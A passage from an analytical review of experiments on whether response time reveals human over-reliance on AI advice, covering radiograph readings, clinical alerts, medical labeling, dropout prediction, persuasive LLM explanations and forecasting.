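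Participants took 1.29 seconds on easy trials and about 1.46 on hard ones. On hard trials, agreeing with the advice was 0.26 seconds faster than disagreeing when the advice was correct, but 0.11 seconds slower when it was incorrect. The reported averages imply that accepting correct advice took about 1.33 seconds and accepting incorrect advice about 1.51.

On hard trials, people took longer to accept wrong advice than correct advice. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fast acceptance were a warning sign of error. Correct answers were about 0.18 seconds faster than errors, and agreeing was about 0.08 seconds faster than disagreeing, which together could explain the pattern.

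This result may not carry over to a physician with a long list of films to read. The dots were already in front of the participants, so checking the advice took almost no extra effort and they had little reason to skip it. Because the advice was never wrong on easy trials, the experiment also can't show how often people in a hurry accept an obvious error.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

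Each of these experiments lacks something needed to separate speed from difficulty.

| Experiment | Did difficulty vary by design? | Was there wrong advice at every level? | Could participants set their own pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, six seconds per answer |
| Van der Biest and colleagues | Yes | No, only on hard trials | Yes, up to three seconds |
| *Raising the Stakes* | No | Not applicable | Yes |
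| Van Maanen and colleagues | No, they chose the easiest fractures | Not applicable | Yes, with messages to hurry |

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) varies difficulty and models completion times with separate baselines for people and tasks, but it studies how well people predict the time they will need with AI, not whether they accept wrong advice.

A better experiment would vary difficulty and the correctness of the advice independently. Researchers could first have one group judge the cases without AI, to find out how hard each case is and how long it takes. A second group would judge easy and hard cases with advice, at their own pace. For each case, a random half of this group would see correct advice and the other half incorrect advice. Since both halves would judge the same case, the case itself could not explain any difference between them.

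The order of the cases should be random too. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study sped up during the session, and Zhang and Reicherts report that overreliance grows with repeated use of an AI. If both happen in the same experiment, a person's later answers will be faster and worse, even if answering faster doesn't cause errors.

The analysis would compare each response time with the usual time for that person and that case. If quick acceptance is a warning sign, people should accept more wrong advice when they are unusually fast, at both levels of difficulty. They should also be worse at distinguishing wrong advice from right. This second test is needed because the results of *Raising the Stakes* suggest that slower people may simply reject more advice of both kinds. If speed reflects only easy cases and skill, neither pattern should remain.

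The main obstacle is the number of cases each person would have to judge. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a person would need 800 cases to see 20 wrong recommendations at each of two levels of difficulty. An AI that is wrong 25% of the time would reduce that to 160, but people would probably notice that it was unreliable and check its advice more carefully than they would a more accurate AI's.

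## Clinical studies: are wrong acceptances faster than right ones?

Physicians may spend as long on wrong advice as on right advice and still reach the wrong diagnosis. This happened in a 2022 online experiment in which 220 US physicians each read eight chest radiographs. The group consisted of 132 radiologists and 88 physicians who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters of the whole group were residents.

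For each film, the physician read a short note about the patient and opened the radiograph in a viewer. The advice appeared only when the physician was ready for it. The physician could then look at the film again, and had to accept, modify or reject the advice. The recorded time starts when the advice appeared, so it leaves out the first look at the film. Physicians did not record an answer before seeing the advice, as they would in a full two-step workflow.

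The advice supposedly came from an AI, but radiologists had prepared it. It was right for six of the eight films and wrong for two chosen at random. Each film therefore came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so the films themselves can't explain a difference between right and wrong advice. Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the film that supposedly pointed to the diagnosis, and the others saw an example film of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own.

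| Explanation | Advice | Average time on the advice | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example film** | Right | 22.7 s | 85.3% |
| **Example film** | Wrong | 23.5 s | 26.1% |
| **Boxes** | Right | 19.0 s | 92.8% |
| **Boxes** | Wrong | 19.6 s | 23.6% |

Accuracy was lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right, by 59 percentage points with example films and 69 with boxes, but the times differed by less than a second. Nobody read the films without advice, so these drops combine the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice.

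The averages are less precise than they look. The printed standard errors for accuracy match the usual formula only if it uses all 1,735 readings in the experiment, but each group had between 191 and 723. If the standard errors for the times have the same fault, readings with wrong advice could plausibly have taken between two seconds less and three and a half seconds more than readings with right advice. Either difference would be of little use to an auditor, because individual times would then have had standard deviations of 16 to 22 seconds.

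A more serious limitation is that the averages include rejections, so slow rejections may hide the fact that wrong acceptances were somewhat faster than right ones. For example, if physicians who saw boxes took 30 seconds whenever they went against the AI, and we count every wrong diagnosis after wrong advice as an acceptance, wrong acceptances would have averaged about 16 seconds and right ones about 18.

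### Eight films, right and wrong advice

The times for individual films vary much more than the overall averages. Each pair in this table lists the time with right advice first and the time with wrong advice second. The last column combines the two kinds of explanation.

| Correct diagnosis | Wrong suggestion | Example film: right / wrong | Boxes: right / wrong | Correct despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
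| **Normal** | Lingular pneumonia | 13.3 / 30.2 s | 17.3 / 16.5 s | 30% |
| **Dislocated collarbone joint** | Pleural plaque | 18.5 / 26.1 s | 13.9 / 20.0 s | 23% |
| **Hiatus hernia** | Normal | 31.3 / 22.7 s | 19.9 / 20.6 s | 21% |
| **Right collapsed lung** | Pneumonia | 26.2 / 21.4 s | 20.1 / 25.8 s | 26% |
| **Upper lobe pneumonia** | Venous congestion | 17.2 / 16.0 s | 14.5 / 23.5 s | 53% |
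| **Rib fracture** | Lung nodule | 27.5 / 23.9 s | 20.6 / 17.7 s | 14% |
| **Pulmonary edema** | Pneumonia | 22.4 / 22.5 s | 25.5 / 17.5 s | 19% |
| **Left collapsed lung** | Pneumonia | 25.5 / 23.9 s | 20.4 / 14.6 s | 19% |

Physicians took longer with wrong advice than with right advice in seven of the 16 comparisons and less time in the other nine, about the split we would expect by chance. Only 19 to 39 physicians saw each combination of film, wrong advice and explanation, so many of the differences may be noise.

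The normal film is the clearest exception. With an example film, physicians spent more than twice as long on the false report of pneumonia as on the correct report of "normal". They may have spent the extra time searching for the pneumonia. But the reports also differ in how much there is to check. Checking "normal" means looking at the whole film, while checking "pneumonia in the lingula" means looking at one place. An example film of a healthy chest may also take less study than one with a subtle abnormality.

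Physicians also did not catch the most errors where they spent the most time. They were most likely to resist the wrong suggestion of venous congestion, but when it came with an example film, they spent 16 seconds on it, less than on any other wrong suggestion shown with an example film. That error may have been easier to see.

With right advice and an example film, the average time was well below an 18-second cutoff for the normal film and well above it for the hernia. But even on the same film, times did not distinguish well between right and wrong advice.

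### Agreement per second

The paper on this experiment also proposes a measure called "simple trust", which is how far a physician's final diagnosis agrees with the AI's, in percent, divided by the time taken in seconds. Quick agreement gives a large positive score, quick disagreement gives a large negative one, and slow responses of either kind score close to zero. The paper suggests that the score can also be understood as "reliance without verification".

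The same average score can describe a physician who always agrees with the AI and one who disagrees half the time. In a simplified version of the score, full agreement counts as 100 and full disagreement as −100, and each is divided by the seconds taken. A physician who accepts four readings after 20 seconds each scores 5 on every one. A second physician who accepts two readings after 5 seconds each and rejects two after 10 seconds each scores 20, 20, −10 and −10, which also average 5.

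Dividing by time also makes the fastest responses count most. Cutting the response time from 5 seconds to 4 raises the score for an acceptance from 20 to 25. Cutting it from 60 seconds to 40 raises the score only from 1.7 to 2.5, though the physician saves 20 times as many seconds. A few people who click quickly can therefore dominate a group's average.

Simple trust was higher with boxes than with example films, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers warn that boxes might encourage physicians to rely too much on an AI that is wrong. They may be right, but the accuracy figures give little support for this. With wrong advice, physicians were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with example films, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since physicians who saw boxes didn't clearly follow more wrong advice, much of their higher simple trust in it probably came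 from taking less time.

Physicians could decide faster with boxes without skipping a check, because a box shows them where to look, while an example film requires them to compare two images and some text. If the same check takes 17% less time, roughly the saving the experiment found with boxes, the score for each acceptance rises by about 20% even if the physicians' trust stays the same.

Agreement and speed are both ambiguous, so the score is too. A physician who spots a collapsed lung before asking for the advice, and then confirms it in three seconds, would score very high on "reliance without verification". A hospital would learn more from separate figures for agreement and speed, each split by whether the advice was right or wrong.

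### Time spent disagreeing

In another experiment, clinicians took longer to decide when they went against a model's recommendation. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 doctors, nurses and other professionals whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. For the first five patients, the model showed only its recommendation and a severity score. For the other five, it also showed the factors behind the score.

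| | Median time when agreeing | Median time when disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| **Score only** | 48 s | 61 s |
| **Score and explanation** | 38 s | 84 s |

Wysocki and colleagues interpret the quick agreements as a sign of over-reliance, and suggest that the explanations made people reflect longer when they disagreed. This is a reasonable guess, but the times only compare agreement with disagreement and are not broken down by whether the advice was right.

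The model was wrong about two patients because it considered only the severity of their COVID-19. One needed a hospital bed for kidney trouble after chemotherapy, but 15 of the 23 participants followed the model and discharged him. Eleven made the same mistake with the other patient.

Participants agreed with the eight right recommendations about 88% of the time, or roughly 162 right agreements against 26 wrong ones. The median time for agreements therefore mostly reflects the right ones. The wrong agreements might have been much faster or slower than the rest without changing the median much.

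By the same arithmetic, participants went against the model about 42 times, and the model was right in about 22 of those cases. So clinicians were wrong about half the time when they disagreed with the model, which was also when they took longest. The longer times may reflect careful thought, but they may also reflect confusion or a need to justify an answer that differed from the model's.

Practice complicates the comparison between the two rows because everyone saw the patients in the same order, with the explanations in the second half. By then, participants knew the layout and may have wanted to finish. Wysocki and colleagues had expected the questionnaire to take about 30 minutes, but the median was 16, and nine people spent less than six minutes on all ten patients combined.

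### Time spent correcting

Wrong advice can also take longer to handle because someone has to correct it. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, observed 18 medical students and graduates as they labeled terms in hospital notes. For every symptom, drug or procedure, participants had to mark the words and choose a label from a medical vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. Mistakes are easy to make because some terms are ambiguous. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

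In the first stage, some participants saw ten suggested labels whenever they marked a term, and could search the vocabulary if none fitted. They took a median of two seconds when the list contained a right label. On terms for which the software had no right label, they took ten seconds, the same as participants who had no suggestions. They noticed that something was missing and searched further more than 80% of the time. They still marked and labeled only about half of these terms correctly, but so did the participants without suggestions, so the difficulty of the terms explains much of the failure.

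To separate difficulty from the quality of the advice, Levy and colleagues removed the right label from some lists that would normally have contained it. Participants who got the altered lists searched further only 73% of the time. They got 53% of these terms right, compared with 76% for everyone else. They seem to have relied on their expectations of which terms the software could handle, and when the right label was missing from a list they expected to be good, some chose the closest label on it. For "echo", a common error was choosing "ultrasonography" without searching for "echocardiogram".

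In the second stage, the software marked many of the terms itself and filled in a label for each, which participants could accept with one click. The times look encouraging at first:

- When the label was right, participants took a median of five seconds, compared with seven for those who worked from scratch.
- When the label was wrong, they took an average of five seconds *longer* than those who worked from scratch.

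The typical participant accepted only 17% of the wrong labels unchanged, so most of the times for wrong labels come from people who noticed the error and then had to find a replacement among 400,000 concepts. They don't show how long participants took when they missed the error. An auditor therefore can't infer from the slow responses to wrong suggestions in the second result that quick acceptances are fairly safe.

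Some of the missed errors look like snap judgments. Ten participants accepted the label "persistence" for a patient with a persistent cough, although the vocabulary defines it as mental perseverance and they could have opened the definition with one click. A quick reader would see nothing wrong with the word, so a participant could compare the label with the note for a second or two and still miss the problem.

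Participants who saved the most time tended to be less accurate, which is closer to what critics of quick acceptance expect. Some accepted labels in less than a second, while the participant with the second-lowest rate of accepting wrong labels took almost twice as long as the median. This is compatible with the finding that people in this small group slowed down when a label was wrong, because that finding compares right and wrong labels and this one compares participants.

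Skill doesn't seem to account for the differences between people. The participant who accepted 58% of the wrong labels had above-average accuracy in the first stage, while the one who accepted only 8% had below-average accuracy. There is also a possible justification for the sub-second clicks. Video showed that the fast participants dealt with the software's suggestions first and then went back to read the rest of the note. Accepting the label "hypertension" next to the word "hypertension" may not take much more than a second.

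The greatest harm in the second stage may have come from the terms participants never marked. Of the terms the software left for them to find, participants with suggestions marked a median of 58%, compared with 74% for those without. Everyone who had suggestions said afterwards that the suggestions made these other terms easier to mark. Timing each acceptance can't detect this kind of reliance, because the person has accepted nothing. It would also miss the reliance of a physician who carefully checks the AI's finding of fluid in the left lung and then doesn't look for the tumor in the right one.

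### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rushing could make physicians accept wrong advice more often, and it could also make each mistake worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumor cells. The experts judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

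A laboratory may need at least 25% tumor cells for a genetic test to work, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. They recorded automation bias, their term for giving in to wrong advice, when a person was right alone but then wrong with an AI that was also wrong. This happened in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

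In those cases, however, the average estimate was off by 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because with 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, a difference of 8.4 points could easily arise by chance.

Their evidence on how far people moved towards the AI is stronger. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's first estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, participants averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. That fits the claim about severity, because a pathologist who moves slightly further towards a bad estimate makes a larger error without necessarily crossing the 25% line.

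Counting only the crossings can overstate or understate the AI's influence. A change from 24% to 26% can count as automation bias, but a change from 80% to 40%, which is 20 times as large, never does. Some of the 38 crossings may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because people often give a somewhat different number when they judge the same image again two weeks later.

The results don't include how long participants took over each estimate, so they can't show whether the 19 wrong judgments under time pressure were faster than the others. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases waiting, which may affect people differently from an on-screen clock.

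### How long clinicians look at alerts

Hospitals have collected far more timing data on pop-up alerts than any experiment could. A doctor might see an alert that two drugs interact badly, or that a patient still needs a flu vaccine. Alert dwell time is the time from when an alert appears until an action closes it. It is similar to acceptance time but also covers alerts the doctor dismisses.

*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 1.2 million interruptive alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Alerts stayed open for a median of 2.4 seconds in the hospitals and 3.6 seconds in the outpatient clinics. Clinicians closed two-thirds of the hospital alerts in under three seconds. Safety alerts stayed open longer, with medians a little over five seconds. The data don't include alerts about drug interactions,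 which the system couldn't time accurately.

Clinicians accepted alerts about as fast as they dismissed them. In the hospitals, the median time was 2.2 seconds to accept an alert and 2.5 seconds to cancel or exit it. In the clinics, accepting was slower, at 3.5 seconds compared with 3.1 for cancelling. Speed by itself therefore can't be a sign of reliance, because flagging every response under three seconds would catch doctors who ignore every alert as well as those who obey every one.

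Short times are hard to interpret because the doctor may already know the alert. One safety alert, about a patient with both an anticoagulant and an epidural, was 26 words long. At four words a second, a first reading would take six and a half seconds, longer than the median time for safety alerts. But a doctor who has seen the alert 50 times can recognize it from its first few words or its shape on the screen, so a minimum reading time based on new text is too strict for familiar alerts.

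Elias and colleagues found that when the clinics introduced a new alert for uncontrolled blood pressure, doctors spent a median of ten seconds on it for the first two months and six seconds from the third month on. The doctors may have learned what it said or stopped reading it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out quick recognition, but they suspect that doctors closed many of the alerts that were dismissed in under two seconds out of habit. They suggest that hospitals consider switching off alerts that doctors routinely close that fast.

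### Quick overrides that were right

In many hospitals, clinicians usually override drug alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite override rates from 49% to 96%. The 112 primary care clinicians in their own study accepted fewer than 1% of alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

Many of these alerts gave clinicians no new information. For the typical clinician, almost a third of the drug alerts in a year were repeats about the same patient. A doctor who looked into an interaction in March and decided that the patient could safely take both drugs can dismiss the same warning in June in two seconds. The measured time leaves out the earlier check, just as it does when a physician studies the film before the AI's reading appears.

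Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders about recommended care when more of the reminders were repeats. The acceptance rate fell by 10% for every additional five percentage points of repeats. The researchers didn't find that acceptance of a new reminder declined steadily over time, which they would have expected if clinicians simply grew numb to it. That slightly favors the explanation that clinicians learn which reminders are uninformative, but a clinician who gets too many reminders could also start dismissing useful ones.

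Alerts can also be irrelevant. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one hospital at first accepted only 11.8% of alerts about very severe drug interactions, and that most of the overrides were justified. One frequent alert appeared when a doctor prescribed two anticoagulants within 14 days, even if the patient was never meant to take them together. Doctors also override alerts because of information that the software lacks or doesn't use. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports that doctors commonly explain that the patient has tolerated the drug before or that they will monitor the patient.

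A doctor can be right to override an alert without having examined it, though. If 90% of alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses all of them unread will be right 90% of the time. In the reverse case, a physician who accepts every reading from a good AI will also usually be right. To find the careless doctor, a hospital would need to look at the 10% of alerts that were relevant.

Logs of which records a doctor opens are more direct evidence of checking than the time an alert spends on screen. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that primary care doctors could open when they chose. After 34% of them, the doctor went straight to the patient's record. The share was 55% for alerts that recommended a medication and 28% for those that only gave information. When the doctor didn't go to the record, the alert stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds,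 which is long for an alert but doesn't show what the doctor did with it.

Opening the record doesn't prove that a doctor checked the recommendation either, because some will have opened it to carry the recommendation out. Others may have known the patient well enough to check the recommendation without opening the record.

### Looking but not seeing

People can also open the right information and still fail to take it in. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) call this "looking but not seeing" in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They are describing earlier human-factors experiments in which some participants followed wrong advice from an automated aid even though they had looked at all the information they needed to recognize the error.

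Lyell and colleagues ran their own prescribing experiment, which shows how strongly a wrong alert can influence decisions. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each list of drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient. Depending on the patient, the software warned about the dangerous drug, gave no warnings, or missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one.

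| Alerts | Missed the dangerous drug | Left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 49% | 7% |
| **Right** | 8% | 5% |
| **Wrong** | 78% | 64% |

The students had a drug reference within easy reach. The instructions told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference and believe it over the alert if the two disagreed. When an alert was wrong, they still left out the safe drug in almost two-thirds of cases. The paper reports errors but not times, so it doesn't show whether the misled students had hurried.

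These errors alone don't establish that the students checked the advice and failed to notice it was wrong, because some students may never have opened the reference. In some human-factors experiments that Lyell and colleagues cite, people who looked up less of the available information followed more wrong advice, as critics of quick acceptance would predict. In others, some people looked up all of the information and still followed the wrong advice.

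Expectation is one possible reason. A student who has just read that a drug is unsafe for patients with kidney disease may open the reference to confirm the warning. If the page contains a routine caution about kidney function, the student may stop reading and not notice that the caution applies only to much higher doses. The air traffic control experiments by Strickland and colleagues suggest a similar process on a shorter timescale.

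Any record of effort has this problem, not only acceptance time. A log can show that the evidence was on the screen, but not whether anyone compared the advice with it. The hospital's log for such a student would show that the alert appeared, the reference opened a few seconds later and stayed open for 40 seconds, and the student then removed a drug the patient needed.

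## Prediction and forecasting studies: do slower decisions use advice better?

A physician who doubts an AI's reading of an image can look again and perhaps see the answer. Someone predicting whether a student will drop out of university can only recheck the grades and fees the AI used, and won't know who was right until the student graduates or leaves. Using advice well on such a task means following it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If slower decisions use advice better, that difference should grow as people take longer to decide.

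### Predicting which students will drop out

The dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues has unusually detailed timings. Its 283 participants each judged 15 students in a two-step workflow, using a table of grades, course credits, family background and debts. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students (73%), and participants never learned whether their own judgments were right.

| Time taken | First answers right | Final answers right |
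|---|---|---|
| **Under 2 s** | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| **2 to 5 s** | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| **5 to 20 s** | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| **Over 20 s** | 64.6% | 66.8% |

First answers were about equally accurate at every speed, but slow final answers were right less often than fast ones. This doesn't show that taking longer made answers worse, because the fast groups almost certainly contain more cases where the AI agreed with the participant. Participants took about half as long in those cases, and an answer that the participant and the AI reach separately is more likely to be right.

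A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If participants' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the AI would have agreed with their first answers 57% of the time, and those shared answers would have been right 84% of the time. When the two disagreed, participants' final answers would have been right only about 55% of the time, given how often they switched. These figures imply an overall accuracy of 71.6%, close to the 72.3% that participants achieved. If the AI agreed with the first answer in 70% of the fastest decisions and 40% of the slowest, that difference alone would explain the whole drop in accuracy from 75% to 67%. Taking longer could have helped people when the AI disagreed with them without the table showing it.

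The format of the explanation also affects which row people fall into. People who read a text explanation took about four times as long as those who got no explanation, so they probably made many of the slowest decisions.

The people who made the fastest decisions were not necessarily skilled, since copying every suggestion would have given the right answer 73% of the time.

### An instruction that most people missed

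In the second round of the study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one of the AI's explanations. It told participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the student's data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who saw it and passed an ordinary attention check, 87% didn't follow it.

The researchers first thought this meant that almost nobody had engaged with the task. They changed their minds when they saw that participants were about as accurate as people who had done it in a laboratory. They also noticed that the instruction had appeared with the easiest student in the set, for whom everyone had already given the right answer and the AI had always agreed.

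The test shows that most people don't read an explanation closely when it supports an answer they already hold. They had worked out that answer from the student's data before the AI's suggestion appeared, so the test doesn't show that they accepted the suggestion unchecked. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. Because the AI never disagreed with anyone on that trial, the test can't show how closely people read an explanation that contradicts them, which is when reading it would be most useful.

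### Who switched, and after how long

Participants abandoned their first answer only 0.68% of the time when the AI agreed with it. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 43% of the time (48% when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong). They could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent, but they still rejected about half of the suggestions that would have corrected a mistake.

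Time spent answering was weakly related to switching. According to the paper, doubling the time spent on the first answer makes a switch 18% less likely, and doubling the time spent on the final answer makes it 13% more likely. Both figures are too large, and the same problem affects the paper's claim that doubling the first time lengthens the second by 26%.

The coefficient behind the 26% is 0.234, and it applies to the logarithm of the first time. If the logarithms are natural ones, as they appear to be, the 26% describes what happens when the first time is multiplied by *e*, or about 2.7:

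- First time × 2.7: second time × e^0.234 = 1.26
- First time × 2: second time × 2^0.234 = 1.18

Doubling the first time therefore lengthens the second by about 18%. The same correction reduces the drop in switching from 18% to 13%, and the rise from 13% to 9%. Both corrected figures are changes in odds, not probability, so a 13% drop would lower a 43% probability of switching to about 40%. The 9% rise could easily be due to chance.

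Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who think longer about a first answer become attached to it. If so, the attachment had little justification, because the slower first answers in the table were no more accurate than the faster ones.

The format of the explanation mattered more than the time. Among people with no experience of AI, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, which would raise a 36% chance of switching to 79%. With text, these participants switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so its accuracy made little difference. Participants who had used AI before did better with text, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. With a bar chart, though, they switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%).

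People also spent the longest on text and bar charts. These formats mostly didn't help them separate right suggestions from wrong ones, as they should have if longer times meant better use of advice. The comparison between formats is imperfect because the first round of the study tested highlighting and a condition with no explanation, while the second tested bar charts and text with suggestions from a different but equally accurate system.

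### Reading time and persuasive explanations

Persuasive writing can lengthen a decision without improving it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 participants predicted either whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

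The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down considerably, but accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and an unplanned exploratory analysis suggested that the increase came largely from wrong predictions. Reliance was no higher with the extremely persuasive explanations than with the neutral ones, even though the extreme ones took people longest.

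The measured time probably includes some reading, even though the clock started only after the last word had appeared. A quarter of the words appeared after a pause of 250 milliseconds and the rest with no pause, an average of about 16 words a second. That is roughly four times the reading speed assumed earlier for a physician. Few participants can have kept up, so they must have done much of their reading after the clock started.

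Reading time doesn't easily explain why people were slowest with the extreme style, because the three kinds of explanation were similar in length and reading level. People may have paused to decide whether to believe the exaggerated language. Times varied so much within the persuasive groups that the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

A prediction experiment in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) makes it easier to see what each element adds. These are the average times for four of its groups:

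| What participants saw | Average time |
|---|---|
| **No AI support** | 41.3 s |
| **Recommendation only** | 41.2 s |
| **Evidence only** | 56.4 s |
| **Recommendation and evidence** | 57.2 s |

The evidence added 15 or 16 seconds whether or not a recommendation came with it, while the recommendation alone added no time. An auditor therefore couldn't infer from the times alone that people who took 57 seconds had weighed the recommendation more carefully than those who took 41.

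### Weight of advice

A person who predicts "drop out" or "graduate" either follows the AI or doesn't. A person who gives a number can go part of the way. Researchers usually measure this with the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gives the formula as:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

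Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates, and an AI then says 80%.

| Final forecast | Weight of advice | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 0 | Ignored the advice |
| **50%** | 0.25 | Moved a quarter of the way |
| **80%** | 1 | Adopted the advice |
| **90%** | 1.25 | Went past the advice |
| **30%** | −0.25 | Moved away from the advice |

Measuring how far a forecaster moves toward the AI's forecast after seeing it is more informative than measuring how close the final forecast is to the AI's. A forecaster who said 78% before seeing the AI's 80%, and didn't change it, ends up very close to the advice without having relied on it.

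Researchers calculate the weight in different ways. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which used the measure in an experiment on apartment prices, ignores the direction of the movement. The forecasters who ended at 30% and 50% would both score 0.25 by its definition, although one moved away from the AI and the other towards it.

The weight can also mislead when the first forecast is close to the advice. If a forecaster starts at 79%, sees the AI's 80% and ends at 83%, the weight is 4, which overstates the advice's influence. If the first forecast equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. In one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops cases where the two differ by less than five units, and sets negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. This keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average, but it also counts people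 who moved away from the advice as having ignored it.

Dropping cases with a small gap between the forecaster's estimate and the AI's removes many of the cases where the two agreed. Those decisions are probably among the fastest, so a study that relates the remaining weights on advice to decision time would miss much of what makes people decide quickly.

Whether a high weight is good depends on the quality of the advice. Testing whether slow forecasters use advice better therefore requires comparing the weights that slow and quick forecasters give to good and bad advice. If quick forecasters move 40% of the way towards both kinds of advice, and slow ones move 60% of the way towards good advice and 20% of the way towards bad advice, both groups have an average weight of 0.4 across the two kinds, but only the slow group distinguishes good advice from bad.

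### Time and the size of a change

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, come close to relating time to the weight of advice. They showed 377 people photographs of 160 faces and asked how likely it was that each person pictured was over 21. Participants set a slider, saw an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and could then move the slider again. The verdict wasn't a number, so the usual formula for weight of advice doesn't apply, but the researchers could measure how far each participant moved the slider.

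Participants left the slider where it was 79% of the time. When they spent longer after seeing the advice, they were more likely to move it and tended to move it further. If the analysis used natural logarithms, doubling the time after the advice was associated with a 21-percentage-point higher chance of a change and a change about 7 points larger on the probability scale. These are big differences, since the average change was about 8 points.

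However, Kovach and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, because moving a slider takes time. Someone who immediately decides to go from 60% to 80% still has to drag the slider, while someone who stays at 60% only has to confirm the answer.

When participants had been nearly certain and the AI confirmed their view, those who left the slider alone still took a median of two seconds to submit their answer. This delay is weak evidence of further thought, because two seconds could be enough to read the verdict and find the button.

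Kovach and colleagues found that the time people spent on their first answer did not, by itself, predict how much they changed it. When the analysis also included the time spent after the advice, people who had been slower at first were less likely to change their answers. This resembles the result in the dropout experiment, but it may partly reflect differences in people's usual pace, since five seconds is slow for one person and fast for another.

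*Raising the Stakes* found the opposite in its lower-stakes group, where longer decision times were associated with keeping one's own answer. Participants in this study had to diagnose each picture again instead of adjusting a slider they had just set, so keeping an answer didn't save them any effort. Whether slower decisions are associated with more or less use of advice may therefore depend partly on which response takes less effort.

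None of these results shows whether slower people moved in the right direction more often. The AI in the face experiment judged 76% of the faces correctly, so moving towards its verdict helped on average. Participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 66% after they saw the advice, still well below the AI's. But the timing analysis measures only movement towards the AI's verdict, so it would produce the same result if slower people followed right and wrong verdicts equally.

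### Forecasting tournaments without AI

The best evidence that time helps forecasters comes from a study of people working without automated advice. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 volunteers in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Over two years, the volunteers could answer 199 questions about political and economic events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date.

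The tournament graded forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the difference between each outcome's probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't) and adds the squares, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. The volunteers averaged 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every outcome the same probability.

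Volunteers who spent longer on a question before forecasting tended to have better scores, with a correlation of −0.30. Question difficulty can't explain this, because Mellers and colleagues compared each score with other people's scores on the same question. The dropout experiment's table isn't adjusted for difficulty, which may be one reason the two results differ in direction.

The table compares quick decisions with slow ones, while the tournament result compares people who were usually quick with people who were usually slow. Someone who cares about forecasting will probably follow the news, read more background and take longer over each question, and any of these could improve the score. Volunteers who took longer over an abstract reasoning test also tended to forecast better, which suggests that taking one's time was partly a lasting trait.

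Other kinds of effort mattered more than deliberation time. Volunteers who revised their forecasts more often had better (lower) scores, with a correlation of −0.49. When the analysis controlled for revisions, intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork, each extra standard deviation of deliberation time was associated with an improvement of only 0.13 standard deviations. A forecaster who returns to a question for 30 seconds every week may do better than one who studies it once for ten minutes, but judging them by average time per forecast would make the first seem less careful.

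Teamwork also complicates the link. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to teams, and team members took longer and forecast better. They probably spent part of the extra time taking advice, by reading what their teammates had written. But the teams also gave them new information, which could have helped even if they had read it quickly.

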